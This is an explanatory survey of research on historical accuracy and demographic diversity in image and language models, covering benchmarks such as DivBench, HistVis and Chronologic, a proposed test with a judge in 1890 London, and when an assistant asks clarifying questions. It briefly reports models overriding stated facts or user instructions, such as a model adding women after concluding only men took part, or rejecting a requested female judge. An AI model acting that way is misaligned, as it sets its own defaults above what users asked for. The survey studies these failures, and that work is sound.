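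| Prompt | Accuracy | Average surplus of races per picture |
|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| Asks for diverse racial groups | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| Adds that people of any race can belong to the group | 56.4% | 2.2 |
| Asks for diverse racial groups, with facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 1.0 |
| Adds that people of any race can belong, with facts from Wikipedia | 69.5% | 1.0 |

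The diversity instructions lowered accuracy by about eight percentage points. They made the pictures more diverse in 55% of the race cases, and nearly two-thirds of those pictures also became less accurate. But DALL·E 3 already showed too many races without any instruction. Some of the extra races may come from the classifier, which has to guess a race for every face it finds.

In the last two rows, a language model read about the event before it wrote the prompt, and the results were more accurate than with no diversity instruction. Asking the language model to think step by step was less reliable. Wan and colleagues describe how it could correctly conclude that only men had taken part in an event, then plan how to include women because the instruction asked for diversity.

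The improvement from Wikipedia is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers found the passages for the prompts in the same way as the passages GPT-4o had used to decide the correct answers, so the prompt writer had seen something close to the answer key. The results for sex may also be unreliable, because for one of the two instructions the table lists the same four scores for DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion, which is almost certainly a copying error.

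DoFaiR's accuracy scores are a fair measure of error only if the diversity instruction comes from the developer and the user doesn't know about it. If a user asked for diverse founding fathers, a system that drew them would be following the request.

DoFaiR penalises only mistakes about history, so a system could do well on it by drawing the same kind of person every time. *Beyond Overcorrection* tests for both faults with a set of 60 prompts called DivBench. Twenty prompts, such as "farmer", leave sex and race open. Another 20, such as "pope", imply a sex, and the last 20, such as "samurai", imply a race. The researchers generated 100 pictures for each prompt and calculated two scores:

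- Precision is the share of the values shown that belong there. If the popes include both men and women, one of the two values is right, and precision is 50%.
- Recall is the share of the possible values that appear. If all the farmers are men, one of the two possible values appears, and recall is 50%.

Nearly all of the nine image models had high precision and much lower recall. They seldom drew a female pope but often drew only one kind of farmer. The exception was Adobe's Firefly, which came first on the combined score despite its lower precision. That ranking depends on weighting precision and recall equally. A developer might reasonably give precision more weight, because someone who asks for a pope and gets a woman has a better reason to complain than someone who asks for one farmer and gets a man.

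The most useful result is about prompt rewriting. The researchers had a language model, Llama 3, fill in the likely sex and ancestry of the person in each prompt, repeated this several times and took the majority answer. With these details added to its prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 had better precision and recall than with any other method they tried, and did better than Firefly on both. Adding attributes at random lowered precision. Rewriting can therefore prevent mistakes like Gemini's if the language model first considers what the request implies, so rewriting itself was not what went wrong there.

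OpenAI tests for what it calls ahistorical and unrealistic bias, using prompts such as "The founding fathers". It reports that pictures had the expected attributes 92% of the time with DALL·E 3 and 97% with GPT-4o. The test leaves out requests that explicitly ask for something inaccurate, because OpenAI wants the model to comply with them.

GPT-4o's pictures of people whose appearance the prompt didn't specify were also more varied than DALL·E 3's, so a system can make fewer historical errors without losing variety. This fits the DivBench result for careful rewriting.

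The remaining errors matter more when a system offers several pictures at once. If each picture has a 3% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, a set of four has an 11% chance of containing at least one wrong picture. At DALL·E 3's error rate, the chance is 28%.

OpenAI doesn't say how many prompts its test used, so it is hard to judge how demanding the test was. The company gives only two examples, one of which, "A stereotypical Indian person", isn't historical. OpenAI describes GPT-4o's score as saturating the test, so a newer model could hardly improve on it.

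OpenAI has published no such figure for its newer image models. Its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) report how well safeguards stop sexual, violent and other forbidden images, but nothing about historical accuracy or how varied the people shown are. Images 2.0 has a thinking mode that can search the web before it draws, much as Wan and colleagues had a language model consult Wikipedia. This may well have reduced historical mistakes.

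### Objects and styles from the wrong period

An image can show plausible people and still misrepresent the past. In *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) tested three openly available models, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 schnell, with prompts of the form "A person listening to music in the 18th century". They combined 100 everyday activities with ten periods, from the 17th century to the 21st, and each model generated ten images per combination. The resulting HistVis dataset has 30,000 images.

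GPT-4o listed anachronistic objects that might appear in each scene, and three other runs of image-reading models, including GPT-4o, then voted on whether each object was there. Stable Diffusion 3 made the most mistakes, with anachronisms in 20% of its pictures of the 19th century and 25% of those of the 1930s. Examples from the three image generators include headphones in the 18th century, a laptop in the 1930s and a smartphone in the 1950s.

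The headphones show how two cues in a prompt can conflict. Most pictures of someone listening to music today include headphones or a similar device, but nobody in the 18th century could have owned one. The date should therefore take priority over the activity, yet the models sometimes included headphones anyway.

The error rates are approximate. People checked 1,800 of the Stable Diffusion 3 pictures, and the automatic method's results matched the majority judgment on only 75% of them. The results differed from that judgment about as often as the method flagged an anachronism, so the true rates could be noticeably higher or lower.

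*AnachroBench* (2026), a newer test, suggests one reason for this. It gives image-reading models historical pictures, some with an inserted object from the wrong period. Several openly available models did much worse on the altered pictures, mainly because they had trouble relating objects to the historical setting. A model with this weakness may recognise a telephone but miss that it doesn't belong in the scene.

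Period also affected the style of the pictures, although the prompts didn't mention style. For the 17th century, 93% of SDXL's pictures looked like engravings, while 86% to 88% of the pictures from each of the other two models looked like paintings. For the 1910s and 1930s, 73% to 82% of each model's pictures were black and white.

An old-looking style isn't necessarily a mistake. Most surviving photographs of the 1910s are black and white, and a user who wants an illustration for an article about the period may expect that look. But someone who wants to see what a street looked like in 1910 would probably prefer colour, and may find it hard to get. Even when the researchers asked SDXL for photographic realism and told it to avoid black and white, its pictures of the 1910s mostly changed to paintings, and 83% of its pictures of the 17th century were still engravings.

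Automatic scoring may even reward such clichés. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) scores pictures partly on whether they accurately reflect the "iconic elements" of a historical period, such as its clothing and technology. Iconic elements are usually accurate, but there are exceptions, such as the Viking's horned helmet.

### The problem of ground truth

Each of these tests needs a ground truth, a set of correct answers to compare the pictures with. This is easy to establish for the founding fathers, and nearly as easy for popes and 19th-century senators, because there are complete lists of the people who held those offices. No such list exists for farmers, soldiers or townspeople, and there is often little evidence of what they looked like.

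Many populations of the past were more mixed than films and paintings suggest. Rome's legions recruited in North Africa and Syria as well as in Italy and Gaul. A Black trumpeter, John Blanke, played at the court of Henry VIII, and a Black conquistador, Juan Garrido, took part in the Spanish conquest of Mexico. Yet DivBench assigns a single race to "roman legionary" and "conquistador". It also puts "olympic medal winner" in the same group, which makes little sense for the modern Games. The group has only 20 prompts, so a few doubtful labels can noticeably change the results.

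These examples are a reason to score unusual cases against a proportion rather than a single correct answer. They don't justify what Gemini did, because a few Black conquistadors are no reason to show a quarter of all conquistadors as Black.

*Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (Jung, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that compares each group's share of the pictures with its share of a reference population chosen to suit the prompt, and reports the largest difference. For the prompt "a 2022 FIFA World Cup athlete", the reference population contains only men, so a system is not penalized for drawing no women.

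Suppose that 90% of the soldiers in some legion were European and 10% were North African. (These figures are invented.) The simplest version of the measure gives the following results:

| What the system draws | Largest difference | Result if only Europeans count as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only Europeans | 10 percentage points | every picture correct |
| 90% Europeans, 10% North Africans | 0 | one in ten wrong |
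| Four races in equal shares | 65 percentage points | three in four wrong |

The third system still scores by far the worst on the proportional measure, but the second is no longer penalised for being accurate. Using the measure requires knowing what the proportions were, however. Jung and colleagues suggest census and labour statistics as possible references, but nobody collected figures like these for most of history.

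For HistVis, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić asked GPT-4o to estimate the plausible shares of each sex and race for every activity and period. They could compare its estimates with real statistics for only three of their 20 categories of activity (education, agriculture and work), only since the 19th century, and by continent instead of race. In these comparisons, the estimates were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points. They could not make a similar check for the 17th and 18th centuries, and they stress that the figures are a rough starting point and no replacement for historical records.

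The rough figures are probably good enough to reveal the largest errors. FLUX.1 drew mostly women in scenes of education in the 17th and 18th centuries, when most pupils and teachers in formal schooling were male, and this error is clear even without GPT-4o's estimates. Smaller differences are much weaker evidence of error. If GPT-4o estimates that 70% of the people in a scene were white and an image model draws 80%, either figure could be closer to the truth.

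GPT-4o's estimates may also suffer from reporting bias and repeat the popular conception of the past that the test is supposed to check. Histories that focus on kings and generals contain little evidence about cooks and sailors. The problem is worse if the image system uses a similar language model to rewrite prompts, because both models could make the same mistake and the test would score it as correct.

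The HistVis prompts also leave out the place. Most people in the 17th century lived in Asia, so a typical person farming at that time was Asian, but an English-speaking user who asks for such a picture may well have a European field in mind. The finding that the models drew too many white people depends on using the whole world as the reference, which the prompt doesn't specify. Adding "in Bengal" or "in Normandy" would have made the correct answer much clearer.

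A later US executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, July 2025), requires the language models that federal agencies buy to "prioritize historical accuracy" and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, but it does not resolve the difficulties described above. It mentions a model that changed the race or sex of popes, founding fathers and Vikings. The order defines language models as models that generate text, and leaves to later guidance how agencies should decide whether the rules cover other kinds of AI, such as image generators.

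Acknowledging uncertainty is harder in a picture than in text. A historian can write that the evidence about a legion's recruits is incomplete, but a picture of a legionary has to show a particular face. The system can still add a caption stating which province it assumed he came from.

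## How to test whether a model follows contextual cues

A model that makes every judge a man will be right about judges in Victorian London without using the period as a cue. To detect this, a test needs requests in which the context determines an attribute and similar requests in which it doesn't.

### Difference awareness and contextual awareness

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) built a test of this kind for questions about social groups. They had reviewed 37 earlier fairness tests and found that a model could do well on 32 of them by treating every group alike. Such a model would be wrong about the US military draft, which applies to men but not to women.

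Wang and colleagues' test has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in only half of the questions in each set. Four sets are about facts, such as US law. For example, a shop that bans headwear may refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, but it generally has to accommodate a hijab. The other four sets depend on values that Wang and colleagues state openly. One of these includes a question about who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party, and the options are a member of the Lakota tribe, a white American, or neither.

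The letters in this table stand for the number of answers of each kind:

| Questions in which | Picks one group | Picks the other group | Treats them alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| the groups differ | A (correct) | B | C |
| the groups don't differ | D | E | F (correct) |

The two scores are:

DiffAware = A / (A + B + C)

CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E)

DiffAware, or difference awareness, is the share of real differences between groups that the model gets right, so it works like recall. CtxtAware, or contextual awareness, works like precision and falls when a model distinguishes between groups that it should treat alike. Unlike precision, it leaves out questions on which the model rightly distinguished between groups but picked the wrong one. Random guessing gives one third on both scores.

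A model needs to do well on both DiffAware and CtxtAware. One that always distinguishes between groups, and picks the right group whenever there is one, scores 1 on DiffAware but only 0.5 on CtxtAware.

In late 2024, Wang and colleagues tested ten models. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on the older fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on either of the new measures, DiffAware and CtxtAware. More capable models scored higher on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware. Telling models to be unbiased lowered their DiffAware scores in nearly every case. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would change its answer to say that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised DiffAware and lowered CtxtAware. A general instruction can make a model distinguish between groups more or less often, but it can't specify when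 the model should. Google had much the same problem when it tuned Gemini.

These scores depend heavily on how the questions are formatted. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, gave 13 models the same questions in 22 formats, which differed only in how they listed the choices and whether the model gave its reasons before or after its answer. Across repeated tests of the same model, the format typically accounted for about 90% of the variation in DiffAware and 85% in CtxtAware. On questions about which of two phrases is more offensive, GPT-5.5's DiffAware ranged from 0.26 to 0.55 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 0.34 to 0.58, so a researcher who used only one format could have ranked either model first.

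### A missing ability or a shortcut?

Models may score low on DiffAware because they don't know when groups differ, or because they know but fall back on the simpler rule of treating everyone the same. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, propose that the second explanation is often right, and call it fairness heuristic substitution. The idea comes from the psychological finding that people faced with a hard question sometimes answer an easier one without noticing.

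If this is right, splitting the task in two should help. Zhang and colleagues had the model first output one word indicating whether group membership mattered in the situation, and then answer the question. They compared this two-step method with four others on ten models, using the four sets that depend on values. The two-step method gave the highest DiffAware in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and set.

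GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the newest models they tested, changed as follows between answering directly and answering in two steps:

| Subject of the questions | DiffAware | CtxtAware | All answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 17% → 42% | 94% → 91% | 57% → 69% |
| Offensive phrases | 27% → 44% | 83% → 88% | 60% → 69% |
| Extra help into occupations | 77% → 90% | 58% → 51% | 60% → 52% |
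| Cultural appropriation | 40% → 56% | 92% → 84% | 68% → 61% |

DiffAware rose on every set, but the model got fewer questions right on two of them. In the first step, it judged that group membership mattered for 97% of the questions about occupations, when it should have done so for 50%. Its final scores on those questions are close to those of a model that always distinguishes between groups, so it had mostly replaced one shortcut with another. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcut has moved from the second step to the first.

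GLM-5.1's results are better evidence for their hypothesis. Its DiffAware on the occupation questions rose from 12% to 79%, and its overall accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. It also improved on harmful assumptions and offensive phrases, and stayed level on cultural appropriation. Kimi-K2.6 improved on the same three sets but lost two points on cultural appropriation.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced the model's first-step answer with either the correct one or its opposite. On the occupation questions, GPT-5.6 Luna was right 86% of the time after the correct answer and 27% after the wrong one, so the first step mattered. On offensive phrases the figures were 69% and 68%, so the two-step method's benefit there came from something other than a correct judgement about whether the groups differed.

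So the models probably have more of this ability than their direct answers suggest, though heuristic substitution explains only part of the results. All the models had to reply without giving any explanation, and a model that reasons before it answers may already do something like the first step without being prompted to.

### When a test measures the wording

A common way to test for bias is to change only the group named in a sentence and see whether the model's output changes. But replacing "president" with "Black president" or "white president" also changes how ordinary the sentence sounds. Since American writers seldom mention that a president is white, "white president" is the odder phrase, and a model may react to that oddness.

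Results in *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* (Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues, 2024) suggest this. The researchers inserted words for six racial groups into three collections of template sentences, and had models label each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. A typical one says that a white cartoonist is a person who specialises in drawing cartoons, which is neutral. For each group, they measured how often a model wrongly labelled a sentence as negative, and subtracted the average for all six groups. If a model wrongly labelled 12% of the sentences about white people as negative and the average was 8%, the gap would be four percentage points.

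In the collection with all three kinds of sentence, most models wrongly labelled sentences about white people as negative more often than average. The pattern often resembled the one for African Americans, and it also appeared to some extent in the other two collections. To check whether it came from training the models for the task, Kohankhaki and colleagues reran the first collection on four models that were only prompted to do the task, and the pattern appeared again.

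Kohankhaki and colleagues think these results are less likely to show prejudice against white people than to reflect the explicit word "white", which makes the sentences unlike most of what the models learned from. They didn't test this directly, and rarity may not be the whole explanation, because Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez found that "white" was one of the least surprising racial terms to add to a sentence. Another possibility is that people tend to write "white" when race is the subject, often in an argument about it, and the models have learned to expect something unpleasant. Whatever the cause, the test doesn't measure how a model treats a white president whose race nobody mentions.

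The effect may be getting smaller. Averaged over the three collections, the difference between the groups with the most and the fewest wrongly negative labels was 21 percentage points for Llama 2 13B and 2 points for the newer Llama 3 8B.

A researcher can compare the effect of an attribute word with that of a neutral word in the same position. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) describes a check on five models that used "white", "Black" and "standing" in the same sentences. "Standing" lowered an accuracy score by 0.01 on average, while "white" raised it by 0.02 and "Black" by 0.10, so adding a word doesn't by itself explain the shifts. But "standing" is an ordinary detail to mention, so this comparison can't rule out an effect from stating something that people usually leave unstated.

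It also helps to reword the sentence without changing its meaning and see how much that alone alters the output. *Compared to What?* (2026) applies this check to an earlier analysis, using paraphrases that changed a similar share of the words. Of the 24 comparisons, 14 had shown an effect beyond random variation, but in 12 of those the effect was no larger than that of a paraphrase.

Prompts that researchers wrote to match can still differ by accident. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from a set of prompts about military recruits, in which a Black 20-year-old is "this young woman" and a white one is "this young person". If a model preferred one recruit, nobody could tell whether race or wording was the reason.

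### A test for "write a scene with a judge"

Researchers can avoid most of this trouble by changing the setting instead of naming the group. For example, to test whether a model takes account of the period, a researcher can add a setting to the request "Write a scene with a judge" and record the judge's sex. In London in 1890 the judge has to be a man, because women couldn't enter the legal profession in England until Parliament changed the law in 1919, while in London today the judge could be a man or a woman.

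The researcher sends the request with different additions, many times each. A model that follows context should respond like this:

| Added to the request | The judge's sex | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | varies, or the scene doesn't reveal it | present day |
| "in London in 1890" | man | nothing invented after 1890 |
| "in London, with gaslight in the courtroom and hansom cabs outside" | man | late Victorian |
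| "in London today" | varies | present day |
| "in London today, to be printed in sepia" | varies just as much | present day |
| "in London in 1890, in a world where women have been judges since 1800" | varies | mostly those of 1890 |
| "in London in 1890. The judge is a woman of sixty." | woman | those of 1890 |

The gaslight and the cabs test whether the model can infer an unstated period. Some evidence suggests that indirect cues have less effect than explicit ones. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) describes an experiment in which four models continued phrases that named an event instead of a year, such as the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina. The models mostly used the past tense, even for events that were still to come. But they may have lacked information about when recent events took place, whereas any model trained on Victorian novels has information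 about hansom cabs.

The researcher adds sepia to a request that already says "today". Sepia alone would weakly suggest an earlier period, because people associate it with old photographs, but it should make no difference when the request gives the date. If the share of male judges still rises, the model is responding to the old-fashioned look rather than to the date.

The alternate history removes the reason to assume the judge is a man but doesn't change the year. A model that still writes only male judges is keeping an assumption the request no longer supports, while one that puts laptops in the courtroom is ignoring the year. The last request states the judge's sex, so a model that writes a man anyway, or objects that no such judge existed, has let a default override what the user said.

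The researcher should add another condition with a detail unrelated to sex or period, such as rain on the windows. If rain changes the results as much as "1890" does, the model isn't responding to the date.

Whoever records the judge's sex in each scene shouldn't see the requests. A reader who knows that the request set the scene in 1890 may assume the judge is a man even if the text never says so. Pronouns usually show the judge's sex, as does a barrister who says "My Lord". Scenes that don't reveal it need a separate category.

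### Scoring the results

To score a model, the researcher needs many such prompts, about other occupations and places as well as judges in London. Suppose there are 100 period prompts, in which the setting rules out one sex, and 100 neutral prompts, in which it doesn't. The model writes ten scenes for each prompt. A prompt counts as narrowed if the character is the same sex in all ten scenes and, for a period prompt, if that is the sex the setting allows.

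In an invented result, the model narrows its output on 90 of the period prompts and 60 of the neutral ones:

recall = 90 / 100 = 0.90

precision = 90 / (90 + 60) = 0.60

A model that narrowed every prompt would have a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.50. The model tested here also has good recall, but it is only a little better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. If it had narrowed five neutral prompts instead of 60, its precision would be 0.95.

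Precision also depends on the mix of prompts. If only 100 of 1,000 real requests had a period setting, the same model would narrow 90 of those and 540 of the others. Its precision would be 90 / 630, or about 0.14, even though its behaviour hadn't changed.

The all-or-nothing rule can also make a small change in the share of men look large. If 95% of a model's characters are men, all ten scenes for a prompt will show men about 60% of the time, because 0.95 to the tenth power is about 0.60. At 99%, they will do so about 90% of the time. A model could therefore get the scores above by raising the share of men from 95% in neutral settings to 99% in the past, which is hardly a response to the setting. The researcher should report the shares as well as the two scores.

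For a single condition, the usual 95% margin of error on a share p from n independent samples is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 50 scenes and a share of 50%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 50), or about 14 percentage points. If 25 of the 50 judges are men, the model's true share of men could plausibly be anything from 36% to 64%. The margin on a difference between two such conditions is about 20 points, so 26 men in one and 34 in the other may be chance. With 400 scenes per condition, the margin on each share falls to about 5 points.

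The formula doesn't work when every result is the same. If all 50 judges are men, it gives a margin of zero, but the model might still make the judge a woman up to about 6% of the time.

Testing a model on fifty scenes from one wording also provides little evidence about how it handles other wordings. Wang and colleagues had this problem with their legal questions because they collected 66 situations by hand and reworded each about 15 times. They estimated the uncertainty with a cluster bootstrap, repeatedly drawing whole situations at random, keeping all the questions about each, and measuring how much the score varied. This gives a wider and more accurate margin of error than treating 1,000 questions as independent.

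### Language models writing about the past

A scene set in 1890 can correctly have a male judge and still get the period's vocabulary, facts or attitudes wrong. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tested how well models imitate prose from 1905 to 1914. They gave GPT-4o a passage from a book of the period, told it the year, and had it continue in the same style. A program that estimates when a text was written dated the real continuations mostly to the early 20th century and GPT-4o's mostly to the 21st. Giving the model 20 examples instead of one didn't help.

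After further training on about 2,000 passages and their continuations, the program could hardly distinguish GPT-4o mini's dates from the real ones. Human readers were harder to fool. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens trained the model again on 200 questions and answers from the period, then asked experts to pick the real period answer to a question from a set of four. The experts chose the real answer 56% of the time, the retrained model's 30%, GPT-4o's 10% and the ordinary GPT-4o mini's 4%.

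Some of the mistakes were ones no writer in 1914 could have made. Depending on the model, up to 20% of answers included a disclaimer that something was not yet known in 1914.

Even experts found it difficult to judge a single passage in isolation. They had to decide, for example, how ethnocentric an answer should be to suit 1914, and they agreed with one another on only 79% of passages. Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) reported a similar difficulty in *TimeCapsule*, for which they trained a model only on Victorian texts. Two humanities scholars mistook about 40% of genuine Victorian excerpts for machine-written ones. That figure is rough because there were only two readers, but it is a reason to compare passages side by side.

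*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu et al., 2026) did this on a larger scale. Its 866 questions come from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930, and each specifies a context, such as a history of education in India that an Indian nationalist published in 1922. A language model compares each answer with the original text and with plausible wrong answers. On the hardest questions, which involve writing a passage or a line of dialogue, the researchers scaled scores so that a genuine answer averages 90.

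| Model | Writing for a stated context | Knowledge and inference | Average error in the apparent date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 65 | 79 years too late |
| GPT-4.1 | 44 | 69 | 28 years too late |
| GPT-5.4 | 68 | 93 | 2 years too early |
| GPT-5.6 | 72 | 92 | 7 years too late |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71 | 96 | 4 years too late |

The problem that Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens found in 2025 has therefore shrunk a great deal. Newer models have the factual knowledge and can target the style of a particular decade with only a prompt. But GPT-6 Astra did no better than GPT-5.6 at writing for a stated context, and both fell well short of genuine period prose. The table has no Claude models because the judges were Claude models.

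In a *Chronologic* experiment that resembles the judge test, Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 each question with the context from a different question. Its score for writing fell from 68 to 54, and its scores on the easier kinds of question fell by 6 or 7 points. These drops show that the model was using the context. But it kept most of its score with the wrong context, so a good score alone is weak evidence that a model has followed the cue.

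The remaining mistakes are mostly exaggerations. Characters in 19th-century dialogue say "thee" and "thou" where real speakers of the time wouldn't have, and women are excessively pious. A model that writes this way is responding to the period but overdoing it. The judge test would miss this because it counts a male judge as correct even when the Victorian court around him is a caricature.

Models are better at spotting such mistakes than at avoiding them. When Underwood and colleagues showed reasoning models their own poor answers next to the real ones, the models picked the real ones 71% to 84% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025), GPT-4.1 was right more than 90% of the time about whether simple events involving US presidents were possible. A model may therefore improve its draft by checking it for anachronisms, which may partly explain why reasoning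 models write more convincing period prose.

### Inference or memory?

A model that always writes a man when the scene is a London courtroom in 1890 may be inferring this from the date and the law at the time, or it may be repeating the usual cast of the hundreds of Victorian courtroom scenes in its training data. For a famous case such as the German soldier of 1943, it may have learned the approved answer from articles about Gemini's mistake. The output is the same in each case, and the difference shows only when a user asks for something less familiar.

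Researchers can remove obscure names from passages in a test's source books and have a model fill in the blanks, to check whether it has learned the books by heart. Underwood and colleagues tried this with four models, which got none right in 240 attempts, so the models probably hadn't memorised the books. They could still have absorbed a great deal from other books of the period.

Another approach is to control what a model is trained on. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model only on text from before 1913. Some later material got in, for example through later volumes of serials that had started before then. The developers could test for knowledge of later events, but found it much harder to test for later social values, which might well affect how a model writes about a judge.

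One can also remove the cue and see whether the output changes. In *Who Warmed the Archives?*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) had six models rate how warm each month had been, on a scale from −3 to +3, from old German descriptions of the weather. Compared with historical climatologists' ratings, the models' ratings were warmer for later texts, by 0.13 to 0.34 points per century. When Creanga and Dinu removed years and phrases such as "Anno Domini" and reran four of the models, the trend hardly changed, so the stated dates weren't causing it. They attribute it to present-day assumptions about the climate. But the texts kept their old spelling, and a model could have recognised the century from that.

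An invented setting gives a cleaner test, because no model can have read about it. For example, a prompt could include two facts about an imaginary country: its courts burned blue candles until the year 700, and only women could be judges there until the same year. The user then asks for a scene with a judge in a courtroom lit by blue candles. If the model consistently writes a female judge, but writes judges of both sexes when the candles are white, it has combined the two facts and can infer an attribute from an indirect cue. It might still rely on memory when the setting is London.

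A test can keep the setting in London and vary the date. Elizabeth Lane became the first woman on the High Court in 1965, and the number of female judges has grown since. If a model follows the date, the judges it writes should all be men in 1890, nearly all men in 1970, and much more mixed today. A model with one stock scene for the past and another for the present would probably switch abruptly between them.

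Some researchers look inside the model because outputs alone can't settle the question. Zhang and colleagues told seven smaller models either that group membership mattered in a question or that it didn't, and recorded which units in the network changed most. They then switched off the 100 units in each layer that responded most strongly to the idea that groups differ. DiffAware scores fell by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with about one point when they switched off random units. The selected units evidently contribute to the answers, but what they represent is less clear. The models received the two options as the words "difference" and "liberty", so some of the units may respond to the words alone.

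A researcher could use the same method on the judge by recording which units respond to "1890" rather than "today", switching them off, and asking for the scene again. If women then appeared as judges while the rest of the scene stayed coherent, the date had been determining the judge's sex. The researcher still wouldn't know whether the model had used the date to work out what the law was or to recall a familiar scene.

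## Assume, vary, state the assumption or ask

A model can follow every contextual cue and still have gaps to fill. "Write a scene with a judge in London today" doesn't specify the judge's sex. "Book a hotel near the office" doesn't specify the price, or even which office if the company has two. The model can assume a value silently, vary it, state its assumption or ask. Each option can waste the user's time or money, so one can compare them like other decisions under uncertainty.

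### What a question is worth

A clarifying question is worth asking if the expected gain from the answer is greater than the cost of asking. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the expected gain as:

V(a | h) = E[ max_y E[U(y) | h, a, o] ] − max_y E[U(y) | h]

Here h is the conversation so far, a is the question, o is the user's answer, y is a possible result, and U(y) is its value to the user. The first term is the value of the best result the assistant could produce after hearing the answer, averaged over the answers the user might give. The second is the value of the best result it could produce now. The formula leaves out the user's time because M R and colleagues limit the number of questions instead. If c is the value the user loses by being asked, the net value of the question is V − c.

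The formula becomes simpler if the answer would settle the matter completely. Let p be the probability that the assistant's best guess is right, and L the loss if it is wrong. Then V = (1 − p) × L, and the assistant should ask if V is more than c.

Suppose one user wants a picture of a doctor and hasn't said whether it should be a photograph or a drawing. Another wants a non-refundable hotel room near the office, and the company has two offices in the city. (All the numbers are invented.)

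| | Picture of a doctor | Non-refundable room |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the best guess is right | 70% | 95% |
| Loss if it is wrong | 30 seconds to ask again | $400 |
| Expected gain from the answer | 9 seconds | $20 |
| Cost of asking | 15 seconds | $1 of the user's time |
| Net value of the question | −6 seconds | $19 |

The assistant should draw the picture without asking, although it is much less sure of what the user wants than it is with the hotel. Asking about the picture is worthwhile only if the assistant is less than 50% sure. It should ask about the hotel unless it is more than 99.75% sure.

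Asking takes the user's time and can also lose them money, so paying to keep a decision reversible can be better than either guessing or asking. Suppose the user is on a flight and can't reply for six hours, and there is a 20% chance that the cheap rooms will sell out by then and the user will have to pay $150 more. On average, waiting for an answer then costs $31, and booking the non-refundable room costs $20. If a refundable room costs $15 extra, the best choice is to book it and tell the user which office the assistant assumed.

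A question is only worth asking if some answer would change what the assistant does. M R and colleagues give the example of a request for a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. The food probably matters more for most purposes, but the table matters more for a furniture catalogue. The assistant may therefore do best to ask first what the picture is for, since the answer affects which other questions are worth asking.

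Stating an assumption is most useful when the user couldn't easily see it in the result. A user can tell at once whether a picture is a photograph, but may not notice that a report on house prices covers only the past five years. Suppose there is a 20% chance that this is the wrong period, and that a user who doesn't notice wastes two hours. The expected loss is then 24 minutes. If a sentence at the top of the report would alert nine out of ten affected users, the expected loss falls to 2.4 minutes, plus a few seconds to read the sentence and the time to redo the report for those who object.

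### Why varying needs a separate reason

In these calculations, choosing at random is never better than choosing the best guess. The best guess for one user is also the best guess for the next user who sends the same request, so a system that serves each user as well as possible will give millions of people the same result.

The exception is a system that produces several results at once, where varying them within a reply helps the user directly. If 70% of users want a photograph and 30% want a drawing, two photographs suit 70% of them, while one of each gives every user an image of the kind they want.

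When each user gets only one picture, varying the style gives some users a worse guess. How many depends on how many users care about the style. If 70% of users want photographs and 30% want another style, a system that randomly produces the two styles in those proportions satisfies 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of users, compared with 70% if it always produces photographs.

The doctor's sex is different, because most people who leave it out probably don't mind. Suppose that 80% have no preference, 12% want a man and 8% want a woman. A system that always draws a man satisfies 92% of users, and one that chooses at random satisfies 90%. With random choice, two more users in every hundred would have to ask again, but about half the pictures would show women.

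That drawback is small, but it still needs a justification from outside the individual conversation. One possible justification is the effect on other people who see the pictures, if that effect is large enough to matter. Another is fairness among users. If the system always draws a man, all the extra work falls on people who want a woman, whereas random choice spreads it over both groups. Neither reason applies to a question such as which number to call in an emergency, where varying the answer would only make it wrong more often.

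Predictability is a reason not to vary. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has specified a preference, and says they let people anticipate what will happen without writing detailed instructions. This is a good argument for keeping the layout of a weekly report the same, but a much weaker one for keeping the sex of a doctor the same in every picture, because few people plan around that.

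### How contract law fills gaps

Courts have long had to decide what people meant by agreements that leave something out. No contract covers everything that might happen, so the law supplies default rules, which apply unless the parties agree otherwise.

Many of these rules are majoritarian, meaning they supply what most parties would have wanted. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in nearly every US state, a court can fill in a missing price with a reasonable one. Most buyers and sellers would have agreed to that, and the rule saves them from writing it down. A majoritarian default works much like a usual value.

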